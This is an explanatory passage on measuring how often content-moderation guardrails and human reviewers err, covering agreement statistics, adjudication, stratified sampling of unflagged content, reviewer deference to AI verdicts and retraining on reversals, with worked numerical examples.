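| First judge: unsafe | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| First judge: safe | 13 | 325 | 338 |
| Total | 49 | 351 | 400 |

Most of the agreement comes from the 325 responses that both judges passed. The second judge passed 26 (42%) of the 62 responses that the first called unsafe. The judges would agree on 76% of responses by chance, and kappa is about 0.59.

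Similar flag rates can hide disagreement too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) put harmful questions to five chatbot models, with and without documents to consult, and had three guardrails judge the answers. LlamaGuard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. These figures imply that, of the answers flagged by LlamaGuard or ShieldGemma, a little under 40% were flagged by both.

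Some of this disagreement came from differences in policy. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. It flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, compared with 15% for LlamaGuard and 16% for WildGuard. ShieldGemma may have applied its own policy correctly to nearly all of those answers. Kappa doesn't show whether a guardrail misapplied a rule or applied a different one.

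Kappa also depends on the number of labels. *Guarding with Judgment*, a 2026 paper by He, Cheng and colleagues, compares an AI judge's labels with those of human reviewers on 50 chatbot answers. With three labels (a safe refusal, a safe answer with a warning, or an unsafe answer), the judge and the reviewers agreed on 80% of the answers, and kappa was 0.70. When the researchers combined the two safe labels, agreement rose to 84%, but kappa fell to 0.67. This was because chance agreement rose from about 34% to 52%, which outweighed the gain in actual agreement.

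### How often people disagree with each other

A disagreement rate between a guardrail and a reviewer is hard to interpret without the rate between two reviewers on the same items. If each reviewer independently gets 5% of items wrong, two reviewers will disagree on 9.5% of items (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). A perfect guardrail would disagree with a reviewer on 5%, a guardrail as accurate as the reviewers on 9.5%, and one that made twice as many mistakes on 14%. A service that found 9.5% disagreement would have no reason to think its guardrail was less accurate than another reviewer, but 14% would be a reason for concern.

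He, Cheng and colleagues measured this human baseline while building a dataset for chatbots that handle images. For each request or proposed answer, a guardrail must either allow it, warn the user, ask for more information (which they call "review") or refuse. If a user asks where the elevator is and the photograph shows a fire, the right action is to warn. If the user asks whether to use an extinguisher with an illegible label, the chatbot should first find out what type of extinguisher it is.

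Two people independently labelled each of 27,819 cases with the full rules in front of them. They agreed on 85.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.755. Most disagreements were about how cautious to be, and only 82 were between allowing and refusing. If the labels are grouped by whether the chatbot should go ahead (allow or warn) or hold back (review or refuse), the published counts imply that the two people disagreed on 8.2% of cases. A guardrail that disagreed with one of them about 8% of the time on that choice would be doing about as well as the other person.

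The baseline has to come from the same items as the guardrail's score. The researchers' own guardrail gave the correct action on 132 of 210 cases (63%) in a part of the test that checked whether it noticed small changes to an image or request. People probably disagreed more on those cases too, so the 63% can't be compared directly with the 85.5%.

#### Asking a second reviewer

The human baseline can also help explain the 100 reversals at the start of this section. Suppose a second, equally careful reviewer judges those 100 items without seeing either earlier decision.

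| Cause of the 100 reversals | Expected reversals by the second reviewer |
|---|---:|
| The guardrail was wrong | Nearly 100 |
| Reviewers carelessly overturn one correct flag in ten | About 10 |
| The rule is unclear and reviewers split evenly | About 50 |
| The rule is clear but people are evenly divided | About 50 |

This test can distinguish guardrail mistakes from careless review, but not an unclear rule from divided opinion.

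Real reversals usually have a mixture of causes, which can produce the same result as a single cause. If half of the 100 reversals were guardrail mistakes and the other half careless reviews, the second reviewer would reverse about 55, much as if the rule were unclear. And if both reviewers made the same mistakes, those mistakes would look like guardrail mistakes.

Agreement among reviewers can also be misleading because reviewers who trained together may all follow an unwritten convention. If the written rule is only "No insults" and every reviewer has learned to permit banter, they will agree with one another and reverse many flags from a guardrail that has only the written rule. The guardrail will seem to be at fault, but the remedy is to write the convention down.

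### How adjudication settles a disagreement

He, Cheng and colleagues settled disagreements with a more elaborate procedure than Meta's third labeller:

1. Two people label the case independently, and so does a language model.
2. The case goes to adjudication if the people disagree, or if they agree but the model disagrees with them.
3. A lead adjudicator and a second language model each propose a label.
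4. Three people who haven't labelled the case vote on the two proposals without knowing who, or what, wrote each one.

Adjudication covered 4,964 cases. The two people had disagreed in 4,032 of them, and in the other 932 they had agreed with each other but not with the model. The second group matters because most procedures treat agreement between two people as final, even though both may have missed the same detail.

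The researchers don't report how many labels the votes changed, but their counts before and after adjudication give some indication. The first column of figures below is the average number of times the two people chose each action.

| Action | Before adjudication | Final labels | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | 16,468 | 16,912 | +3% |
| Warn | 4,460 | 3,838 | −14% |
| Review | 3,004 | 2,312 | −23% |
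| Refuse | 3,888 | 4,757 | +22% |

Adjudication reduced the number of intermediate labels and increased refusals by more than a fifth. At least one of the two people had chosen "refuse" in 4,562 cases, but 4,757 cases ended with that label, so in at least 195 cases the final label was "refuse" although neither person had chosen it. A guardrail that refused in those cases would have disagreed with both people and still counted as correct.

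It is less certain whether the new labels are better. The voters may have noticed hazards that the first two people overlooked, or they may have preferred whichever proposal sounded more cautious. Experienced reviewers could check this by judging a sample of the changed labels without seeing the proposals.

The choice of cases for adjudication also favors the model. When two people agreed on a label, it was adjudicated only if the model disagreed, so mistakes shared by all three were never reviewed. All three agreed on 22,855 cases, so even a small rate of shared mistakes would leave hundreds of wrong labels. Because adjudication could change an agreed label only where the model disagreed, the final labels may also resemble the model's judgments more than the people's, which would give an advantage to any guardrail that makes similar judgments. Adjudicating a random few hundred of the agreed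 cases would show how serious the problem is.

### Estimating errors without a reference label

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating how often each judge is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. They were concerned with medical records, in which several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient. The method also suits moderation if several judges, human or automated, label the same items. In outline, it works like this:

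1. Guess the right label for each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and count each judge's mistakes.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to judges who made fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges make their mistakes independently, and each is equally likely to be wrong about violating and permitted items. For each pair, let c be twice their agreement rate minus 1. The first judge's error rate e₁ then follows from the three agreement rates:

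(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If a guardrail agrees with each of two reviewers on 86% of items, and the reviewers agree with each other on 90.5%, the values of c are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.81. The right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and the guardrail's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 5% for each reviewer. (The formula assumes that every judge does better than chance.)

The method fails when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two guardrails trained on the same data are wrong about the same 100 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer is wrong about 50 others. The guardrails agree with each other on every item and with the reviewer on 85%.

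| | Actual error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| First guardrail | 10% | 0% |
| Second guardrail | 10% | 0% |
| Reviewer | 5% | 15% |

The formula ranks the reviewer as less accurate than the two guardrails, when the reverse is true. It counts the guardrails' agreement as evidence that both are right, so it attributes their shared errors to the reviewer. A third guardrail with the same fault would strengthen this false conclusion.

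Shared mistakes are likely because guardrails often learn from similar data, and one trained on reviewers' decisions can learn their mistakes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of their three guardrails flagged it. When they read the answers themselves, they found some that the guardrails had passed but probably should have flagged, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. If all three guardrails passed such an answer, comparing their decisions could not have revealed the mistake.

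The majority rule, which counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three guardrails flagged it, had a further weakness. ShieldGemma hardly ever flagged answers about fraud, so an answer on that subject usually needed flags from both of the other guardrails to count as unsafe.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each item has one right answer. If four out of ten reviewers always wanted to keep satire that the other six would remove, the method would treat the four as unreliable and give their judgments less weight. That is reasonable if they are misreading a clear rule, but not if they understand the rule and have different values.

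### What platforms must publish in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for their automated moderation. Services must also describe their automated tools and state exactly what they use them for. They must report how many complaints they received from users and how many decisions they reversed as a result.

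In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy or specify which reference labels and content to use to measure it. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. By that measure, the guardrail in the million-message example scores 99.4% and one that flags nothing scores 99%. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision and recall instead. These would make the difference between the two guardrails clear, because one that flags nothing has a recall of zero.

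*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates to make the reports comparable. The largest platforms had to use them from July 1, 2025. They report every six months and have two months after each period to publish, so their first reports in the new format were due by the end of February 2026. Common templates and dates make the figures easier to find and compare side by side, but they can't make two error rates equivalent if the platforms had different content, rules or reviewers.

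Figures for Facebook and Bluesky show the difficulty, although neither comes from a report under the Act. Meta estimates that Facebook's precision was around 91% in mid-2026, while the Bluesky labels that Majumdar and colleagues checked had a precision of about 84%. This difference is not enough to conclude that Facebook's moderation is more accurate.

Meta's own labellers used Meta's rules to decide what counted as an error, while outside researchers used Bluesky's. Labellers who know how their company usually interprets a rule may accept decisions that an outsider would reject. Meta's figure also covers enforcement actions across Facebook, while Bluesky's covers labels such as "rude" and "intolerance", about which people often disagree. Both figures include decisions made by people.

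Prevalence alone could also account for the gap. The guardrail in the million-message example would have a precision of 84% on a platform where 2.8% of messages broke the rules and 91% on one where 5.3% did. To compare the two companies' guardrails fairly, someone would have to run both on the same posts, under the same policy, and have the same reviewers judge the results blind. Rao and colleagues found that validated methods and even shared terms for monitoring AI systems in use are still at an early stage, so such a test would first need agreed definitions.

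## Which items people must check for failures to show

With agreed definitions, a service must still decide which items people should check. An error rate describes only the items that people judged, and on most services those are mainly items the guardrail flagged. A guardrail measured mainly on flagged items can appear to improve while it lets far more abuse through.

### What flags and appeals leave out

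Suppose the service in the million-message example raises its guardrail's threshold. The guardrail then catches 50% of the 10,000 violations instead of 90%, and wrongly flags 0.05% of permitted messages instead of 0.5%.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| False positives | 4,950 | 495 |
| Reversal rate, among flagged messages | 35.5% | 9.0% |
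| False negatives | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Reviewers who check every flag see their reversal rate fall from 35.5% to 9.0%, but they miss the fivefold rise in missed violations because messages the guardrail passes don't enter their queue.

Appeals cover a smaller set of items, chosen by the users themselves. Suppose that, at the original threshold, 10% of users whose messages were wrongly removed appeal and only 2% of the others do. Then 495 of 675 appeals (73%) are justified. If spammers appeal automatically, so that 20% of rule-breakers appeal and only 5% of users whose messages were wrongly removed do, only 12% of appeals are justified. In both cases, 35.5% of the removals were wrong. Facebook found that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, but the share of all its Arabic takedowns that were wrong could be higher or lower.

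User reports reveal missed violations only when someone sees them, objects to them and takes the trouble to report them. A racist post may go unreported in a group whose members all agree with it. Reporting illegal content in the EU also takes considerable effort, because Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires a notice to explain why the content is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting as still cumbersome on the major platforms.

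### What a sample of everything found on Twitter

To find such posts, someone has to look at content that nobody flagged or reported. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started from all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter (now X) in 24 hours in September 2022. In each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a probability proportional to the likes, replies and reposts each tweet received in its first ten minutes. The second sample gives a better idea of what people saw. Together with similar samples from four countries, they had 540,000 tweets. Three native speakers labelled each one under Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct.

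On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, 80% of those were still online. Hateful tweets were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than comparable harmless ones, a difference within the margin of error. For scams, the gap was 29 points. Popular hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear than obscure ones.

The audit measures Twitter's whole moderation system, so it doesn't show how many of these misses came from the guardrail. Software may have flagged some of the tweets and reviewers may have left them up. The labellers agreed with one another only moderately, and the tweets date from just before the company's sale. Still, even a careful review of Twitter's flags could not have produced the 80% figure.

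### Sampling where misses are likely

An audit of this kind takes a great deal of labelling. At a prevalence of 0.29%, 30,000 random tweets contain only about 87 hateful ones. The misses in the million-message example are rarer still, with 1,000 violations among 986,050 unflagged messages. A random 1,000 of those messages contains one violation on average, and the chance that it contains none is

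(1 − 1,000 / 986,050)^1,000 ≈ 0.36

So a service that checked 1,000 unflagged messages would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no misses. To find about 100 misses, it would have to check nearly 100,000 messages.

The guardrail's scores can narrow the search, because a message that scored just below the threshold is more likely to break the rules than one that scored near zero. Suppose the 19,721 highest-scoring unflagged messages, which are 2% of the total, contain 700 of the 1,000 misses. The service divides the unflagged messages into two groups, called strata, and draws 500 from each.

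| Stratum | Messages | Misses | Sample | Expected finds | Messages each find stands for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest-scoring | 19,721 | 700 | 500 | 18 | 39 |
| The rest | 966,329 | 300 | 500 | 0.16 | 1,933 |

The first sample finds about 18 violations. The service can't simply add these to any finds from the second sample, because it checked one in 39 of the high-scoring messages and only one in 1,933 of the rest. It has to weight each find by the number of messages it stands for:

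estimated misses = N₁ × (x₁ / n₁) + N₂ × (x₂ / n₂)

For each stratum, N is the number of messages, n is the number sampled and x is the number of violations found. If the first sample contains 18 violations and the second contains none, the estimate is about 710. One violation in the second sample would add about 1,930, raising the estimate to about 2,640.

The second sample has an 86% chance of containing no violations, which gives an estimate near 700, and a 14% chance of containing at least one, which gives an estimate of around 2,600 or higher. Both are far from the true figure of 1,000. Over many repetitions the estimates would average 1,000, but hardly any single estimate would be close to it. The guardrail's true recall of 90% would appear to be 93% in the first case and 77% in the second.

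#### Where the uncertainty comes from

If p is the true share of violations in a stratum, the variance of the estimate is approximately

N₁² × p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + N₂² × p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂

The first term is about 27,000 and the second about 580,000. The low-scoring messages therefore account for about 96% of the variance but only 30% of the misses. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 780, compared with 990 for a simple random sample of 1,000. The equally divided sample finds 18 times as many violations as the simple random sample, but its standard error is only about a fifth lower.

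A service that wants examples of what its guardrail misses should sample mostly high-scoring messages. To estimate the total number of misses, it should instead draw about 180 high-scoring messages and 820 of the rest, which lowers the standard error to about 650, though the estimate is still rough. Even if reviewers find no violations among 500 low-scoring messages, up to 0.6% of that group, or about 5,800 messages, could still break the rules.

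Reviewers' mistakes get the same weights as their correct finds. A reviewer who wrongly marks 0.5% of permitted messages as violations will mark two or three in the second sample, which would add nearly 5,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate. An expert should therefore confirm every violation found among the low-scoring messages before it enters the calculation, which takes little work because there are so few.

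Classifier scores vary in how well they separate violations from other content. In the Twitter audit, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that classifiers scored highest. Hate was about 30 times as common there as in the remaining tweets, but the other half was scattered among those lower-scoring tweets. The classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages, so a service that samples by score should form separate strata for each language. Otherwise a low-scoring Arabic threat would share a stratum with millions of harmless English posts.

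Violations that the guardrail confidently misclassifies as harmless will also be among the low-scoring messages. To find more of them, the service could define its strata by a different model's scores or by user reports. The weighted estimate stays unbiased with any choice of strata, as long as every message has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### When confidence selects the wrong items

Services often use a guardrail's confidence to decide which items reviewers see, as in the earlier example where comments scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 go to a person. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether confidence selects the right items, using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Yadav deliberately included many contested comments and also kept a random sample of 24,965 for unbiased estimates.

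The guardrail was a commercial model that the paper calls "System One" to keep the product anonymous. It returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. Yadav asked it ten yes-or-no questions at once about each comment: whether it was toxic, whether it fit each of six narrower categories such as insult or threat, and whether it showed each of three cues such as sarcasm. Yadav then derived two measures of uncertainty from the answers.

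The first measure is the model's own confidence about the main question. If p is the probability it gives to "toxic", its uncertainty is

1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The second measure, the spread across sub-questions, is the average over the six narrower headings of

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where q is the model's probability for that heading. H is also highest at 0.5, so the spread is large when the model is undecided about several headings, even if it is sure about the main question.

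The model gave the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96% probability of toxicity, so its uncertainty by the first measure, which is based on confidence, was only 0.08. Yet only 59% of raters called the comment toxic. This mismatch was typical. At picking out the quarter of comments that divided raters most, confidence had a ROC AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing, while the spread reached 0.75.

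#### Divided comments and costly decisions

Confidence did better at a different task, avoiding high-cost mistakes. Yadav's main calculation sets the cost of leaving a toxic comment up at 5 units, removing a harmless one at 1, and asking a person at 0.5. If a comment has probability p of being toxic, the average cost is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it. Removal has the lower average cost when 5p is greater than 1 − p, so the cost-optimal threshold is p = 1/6, or about 0.167.

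| Probability that the comment is toxic | Cheaper automatic action | Expected cost | Saved by asking a person |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | Leave up | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.167 | Either | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | Remove | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | Remove | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | Remove | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Human review is most useful at the threshold. It has no benefit at 0.50, where raters are most divided, because removing the comment automatically is no worse than asking a person to review it.

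Yadav summarised the penalty over every possible amount of human review in one score, where lower is better. Choosing comments by the model's confidence scored 0.504. Choosing them by spread scored 0.542, barely better than choosing at random (0.546). With perfect knowledge the score would have been 0.417. Confidence did better than spread in 12 of the 15 combinations of penalties Yadav tried, including this one. Spread did better only when the penalty for a missed violation was just twice that for a wrongful removal.

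This success was largely luck. The model exaggerates toxicity, so when it reported a probability of 0.5, only about 24% of raters had called the comment toxic. That is close to the threshold of 0.167, so the comments the model was unsure about happened to be the ones where a person's help was most useful. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing the comments nearest 0.5 did slightly worse than choosing at random. A service with accurate probabilities should instead send people the comments with the highest expected cost (the third column of the table).

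The signal a service uses to select comments for review affects what its log contains. A service that selects by confidence may rarely show reviewers the sarcastic or coded comments that divide people, so such comments will seem uncommon in its log. If it selected by spread, reviewers would see more of them, and the disagreement rate would probably rise even though the guardrail's accuracy had not changed.

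The result comes from one product and one main dataset. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the spread's ROC AUC was only 0.52. Yadav suggests that the sub-questions, written for toxicity, no longer matched what people disagreed about. The test across several models used just 435 comments. Spread helped for System One and a general language model, but Perspective API's confidence identified the divided comments better than its spread did (0.75 against 0.68). The cost calculation treats the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic, which makes little sense when people disagree because their values differ.

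### Why reviewers should not see the verdict

Even a well-chosen sample gives a misleading disagreement rate if reviewers see the guardrail's decision. Sekwenz and colleagues had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the provision of German law that applied. One group, shown a single AI suggestion with a short rationale, chose the right provision 87% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. A second group, shown arguments for and against several provisions, chose the right one 82% of the time when the AI's arguments favoured it and 74% when they favoured a wrong one.

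Reversing a flag is simpler than choosing a legal provision, but deference could still distort the guardrail's measured precision. If reviewers corrected only 46% of the 4,950 false positives in the million-message example and left the correct flags alone, they would reverse 2,277 flags. The guardrail's precision would then appear to be 84% when it was really 65%.

The participants in that experiment were ordinary users, but *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied people doing a similar job at work. At a company that generates video ads with AI, reviewers check each scene for faults, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. When reviewers could see an AI judge's findings, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes in 60 ads. Two reviewers who later saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of these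 two had reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

The gap may have arisen because the reviewers deferred to a bad judge, because the findings drew their attention to real faults, or both. Nobody labelled those 60 ads independently, so the true number of faults is unknown. The reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's product findings, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes with blind labels. This suggests some deference, although that set probably contained fewer faults. The person who reviewed the ads both with and without the findings seems to have lost concentration without them. That reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, and the typical time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5.

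When reviewers defer to the guardrail and their answers become reference labels, the guardrail's test results look better. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to excerpts from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions moved people's labels toward the model's, and the model scored significantly higher when the researchers tested it against those labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

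In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), an AI judge sorted chatbots' replies to failed database lookups into three categories, and a person checked some of its labels. The person agreed with all 30 labels in a batch where they were visible. In another batch of 32, where the labels were hidden, Cohen's kappa was 0.85, which corresponds to agreement on 29. Half of the second batch came from a rare category that was absent from the first, so its replies may have been harder to label. That difference, or chance, could explain the three disagreements as easily as the hidden labels could.

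#### Evidence that deference varies

People don't always follow a machine. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether chatbot conversations were toxic. Each person saw a strong model's verdict alone for some conversations and no verdict for others. They answered correctly 48.2% of the time with the verdict and 49.8% without it, though they should have done better by simply following the model. A description of relevant cues in the conversation raised accuracy to 60.9%.

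Expertise probably matters too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that didn't. The evidence for this bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, so experiments with crowdworkers may overstate how much professional moderators defer to a guardrail. However, the ad reviewers were doing their own job, and their answers still changed a great deal.

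The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Even the number of steps needed to disagree can matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. Many review tools could have the same effect, for instance if reviewers can confirm a flag with one click but must write a reason to reverse it.

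Visible suggestions can also improve decisions. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and merchants and tended to favour the more powerful party. Suggestions presented as coming from AI reduced most of these biases and strengthened a few. But the researchers had carefully prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgments, so the result shows the effect that good advice can have.

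#### How to hide the verdict

A service can keep the benefit of suggestions and still measure disagreement properly by having reviewers record a decision before they see the guardrail's verdict. They can then change their decision after seeing it. The service uses the initial decision to calculate the disagreement rate and the final one to determine what happens to the item. This takes longer, so the service might do it for only a random sample of a few percent of items.

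Hiding the label isn't enough if every item in the queue was flagged, because a reviewer who knows this also knows the guardrail's verdict. The service has to mix in items the guardrail passed. If these are mostly high-scoring, the reviewer can't easily guess which items were flagged, and reviewing them also provides part of the stratified sample described above.

### Errors that guardrail and reviewer share

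Blind review can't reveal a mistake that the guardrail and the reviewer both make. If both pass a coded threat or both remove a harmless joke, the log records an agreement. The Reddit audits found cases where a guardrail's decision matched the moderator's but had no basis in the rules.

Errors that reviewers share with a guardrail make the guardrail look better than it is. Suppose people checked every unflagged message in the million-message example, and an expert then confirmed each violation they found. If the reviewers overlooked 40% of the 1,000 misses because the same disguised wording fooled them, the service would count 600 misses and estimate recall at 94% instead of 90%. If they overlooked only 5% of the misses, at random, the estimate would be much closer to 90%.

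The ad reviews suggest that people tend to overlook what software overlooks. In scenes that more than one person checked, 26 of the 29 product faults that the AI judge missed were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it flagged. Some of those 26 may not have been faults, and the judge's findings on screen had directed everyone's attention to the 260. But if the lone reviewers were right, their colleagues made the same mistake as the judge. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) suggests the same for moderation dilemmas, since shared errors seem most likely in cases that are hard for both.

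People and software can also share a bias against certain speakers. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cinoo Lee, Kristina Gligorić and others, which found that both humans and machines silence people who share their encounters with racism. A post that quotes a racist insult to describe being its target can look like abuse to both a classifier and a hurried reviewer. If both remove it, only the user knows about the mistake, and they may not appeal.

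#### Finding what both missed

To find errors that the guardrail and the usual reviewers share, a service needs a judgment that doesn't depend on either. In an expert audit, specialists judge a sample that includes items on which the two agreed. The specialists need more time and context than ordinary reviewers, and preferably different training, or they may repeat the same mistakes. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms, but an audit finds shared errors only if the auditors judge individual posts again.

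Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content* describes another kind of outside check, in which 863 registered users made 8,588 decisions about real comments that an AI-assisted system and professional moderators had already judged. The three sets of decisions differed substantially. If the software and the professionals made the same decision about a comment but most users disagreed with it, that comment would be a good candidate for expert review. The decision wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because the users may have disliked the rule.

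Planted test items provide a more direct check. Experts first settle an item's correct label, and the service then sends the item through the guardrail and the review queue without telling reviewers that it is a test. If the guardrail and the reviewers both get the same 10% of a certain kind of item wrong, 30 planted items of that kind have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one shared error.

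It is difficult to choose check items that are hard enough. Schroeder and colleagues mixed two check questions into each person's 20 excerpts, and people failed 11.6% of them. They had chosen questions that nearly everyone agreed on in an earlier trial. This is a sensible way to catch inattention, but it excludes anything that fools most people. Check items also cover only the failures that someone thought to test for. A new coded insult won't be included until someone outside the review process has noticed it.

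Reports from users, journalists and researchers can reveal such cases. These reports are as self-selected as appeals, so they can show that a type of failure exists but not how common it is. Once a service knows about the type, it can search for similar posts, plant new test items and sample such posts as a separate stratum in the next audit. Outside researchers can estimate how common a failure is only if they can sample the platform's content themselves. Tonneau and colleagues could do this because Twitter's data was then widely available to researchers, and they warn that such access is shrinking.

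## Whether feeding disagreement back improves the guardrail

A harmless post that a reviewer restores, or a threat that an audit uncovers, can become a training example for the next version of the guardrail. This should help if the guardrail was wrong, but retraining on the reviewer's decision can make the guardrail worse if the reviewer was wrong or the rule was unclear.

### Matching the repair to the cause

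The guardrail gave the comment under the friend's photograph a bullying score of 0.72, and a reviewer reversed the flag. The right fix depends on why the guardrail and the reviewer disagreed.

| Why they disagreed | Repair |
|---|---|
| The guardrail misread a joke | Retrain the guardrail, show it more of the conversation, or move the threshold |
| The reviewer missed a threat in the second half | Reinstate the flag, and correct or retrain the reviewer |
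| The rule doesn't say whether banter counts | Rewrite the rule, as OpenAI's policy experts did with GPT-4, and relabel old examples |
| People differ about such jokes | Send similar comments to people, or choose openly whose judgment to follow |

Suppose the reviewer missed the threat, but the service blames the guardrail. The service labels the comment as permitted and adds it to the training data, and the guardrail learns to discount threats that follow a joke. If the service instead raises the review threshold from 0.60 to 0.75, this comment will pass without review, but so will every other comment that scores between 0.60 and 0.75, including real bullying.

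If the rule says only "No insults", one reviewer may restore a joking insult and another may remove a nearly identical one. Retraining on both decisions gives the guardrail contradictory examples. The guardrail will probably become less certain about banter and send more of it to reviewers, who will go on disagreeing. Adding a sentence about jokes to the rule could have settled both cases. But if the rule was already clear and a reviewer made a mistake because they were tired, a new exception for jokes would mainly give bullies an excuse.

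Someone has to review the disputed items before the service changes anything. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) presents a system for AI agents in which developers or security analysts periodically review misclassified conversations, though not every observation leads to a change. These reviewers may widen the agent's permitted scope if it excluded a legitimate request, or add a new kind of attack to a blocklist.

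*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* recommends that human experts judge content that depends on values, culture or ambiguous intent, with a language model supplying reasons to help them. Those reasons may also sway the experts, so decisions made with this help are less suitable as training labels.

### The retraining loop

When the guardrail really was at fault, a careful service can correct it in six steps:

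1. **Collect.** The service stores each reversal with the guardrail's score and the version of the rule in force. It keeps confirmed flags too, so that the guardrail doesn't forget what it gets right.
2. **Adjudicate.** A more experienced person judges each disputed item without seeing the earlier decisions.
3. **Relabel.** The service adds the item to the training data with its settled label, and looks for older examples with the same mistake.
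4. **Retrain.** The guardrail learns from the corrected data.
5. **Test on a fixed set.** The old and new versions judge the same items, none of which the service used for training. If the test changed between versions, an easier test could look like a better guardrail.
6. **Run silently.** Both versions score live messages for a few days, but only the old version's decisions take effect. People then check messages on which the two versions differ.

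*Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a similar loop for an open-source tool that monitors Telegram. Users' corrections form a reference dataset, and developers reserve part of it to test each new model or prompt. The tool may need a separate interface to resolve conflicts between users' corrections. The researchers also want positive feedback, because error reports alone give a one-sided picture of the classifier.

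Blind adjudication keeps the guardrail from being trained on its own answers. In the video ad reviews that Agarwaal and colleagues studied, accepting an AI judge's finding copied the judge's description of the fault onto the reviewer's own mark. Reviewers kept that description 91% of the time, so most of the fault types in their labels came from the judge. A judge retrained on those labels would mostly learn to reproduce its own descriptions.

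*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a self-updating guardrail in production that is retrained from the base model each round, using all the examples kept so far. The system keeps 50–70% of each batch of 4,000 examples, including some that are already easy for the guardrail. Results got worse when the researchers dropped the easy examples. If a new version does badly in testing, the system generates new training data, and after a second failure it hands the problem to a person.

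*LiSA* (2026) avoids repeated retraining by keeping the guardrail fixed and periodically turning users' corrections into written policies that the guardrail consults. Because users report few errors and some reports are wrong, a broad policy takes effect only when enough reports support it. When similar cases have opposite labels, the system writes a narrower policy. This makes it harder for one mistaken report to change many decisions.

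### Why reversals teach a guardrail to flag less

The feedback loop has a serious flaw if all its corrections come from flagged items. Reviewers can confirm or reverse a flag, but they never catch items that the guardrail wrongly passed, so every correction pushes the guardrail toward flagging less.

The effect can also be hard to undo. Suppose reviewers keep misreading a coded threat as a joke and reversing the flags on it. After retraining on those reversals, the guardrail lets such threats through, so they no longer reach the review queue. Even if the reviewers later learn what the code means, they will have no flags to uphold.

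In the million-message example, retraining on reversals might eliminate four-fifths of the false positives but also lower recall from 90% to 80%.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| False positives | 4,950 | 990 |
| Reversal rate, among flagged messages | 35.5% | 11.0% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| False negatives | 1,000 | 2,000 |

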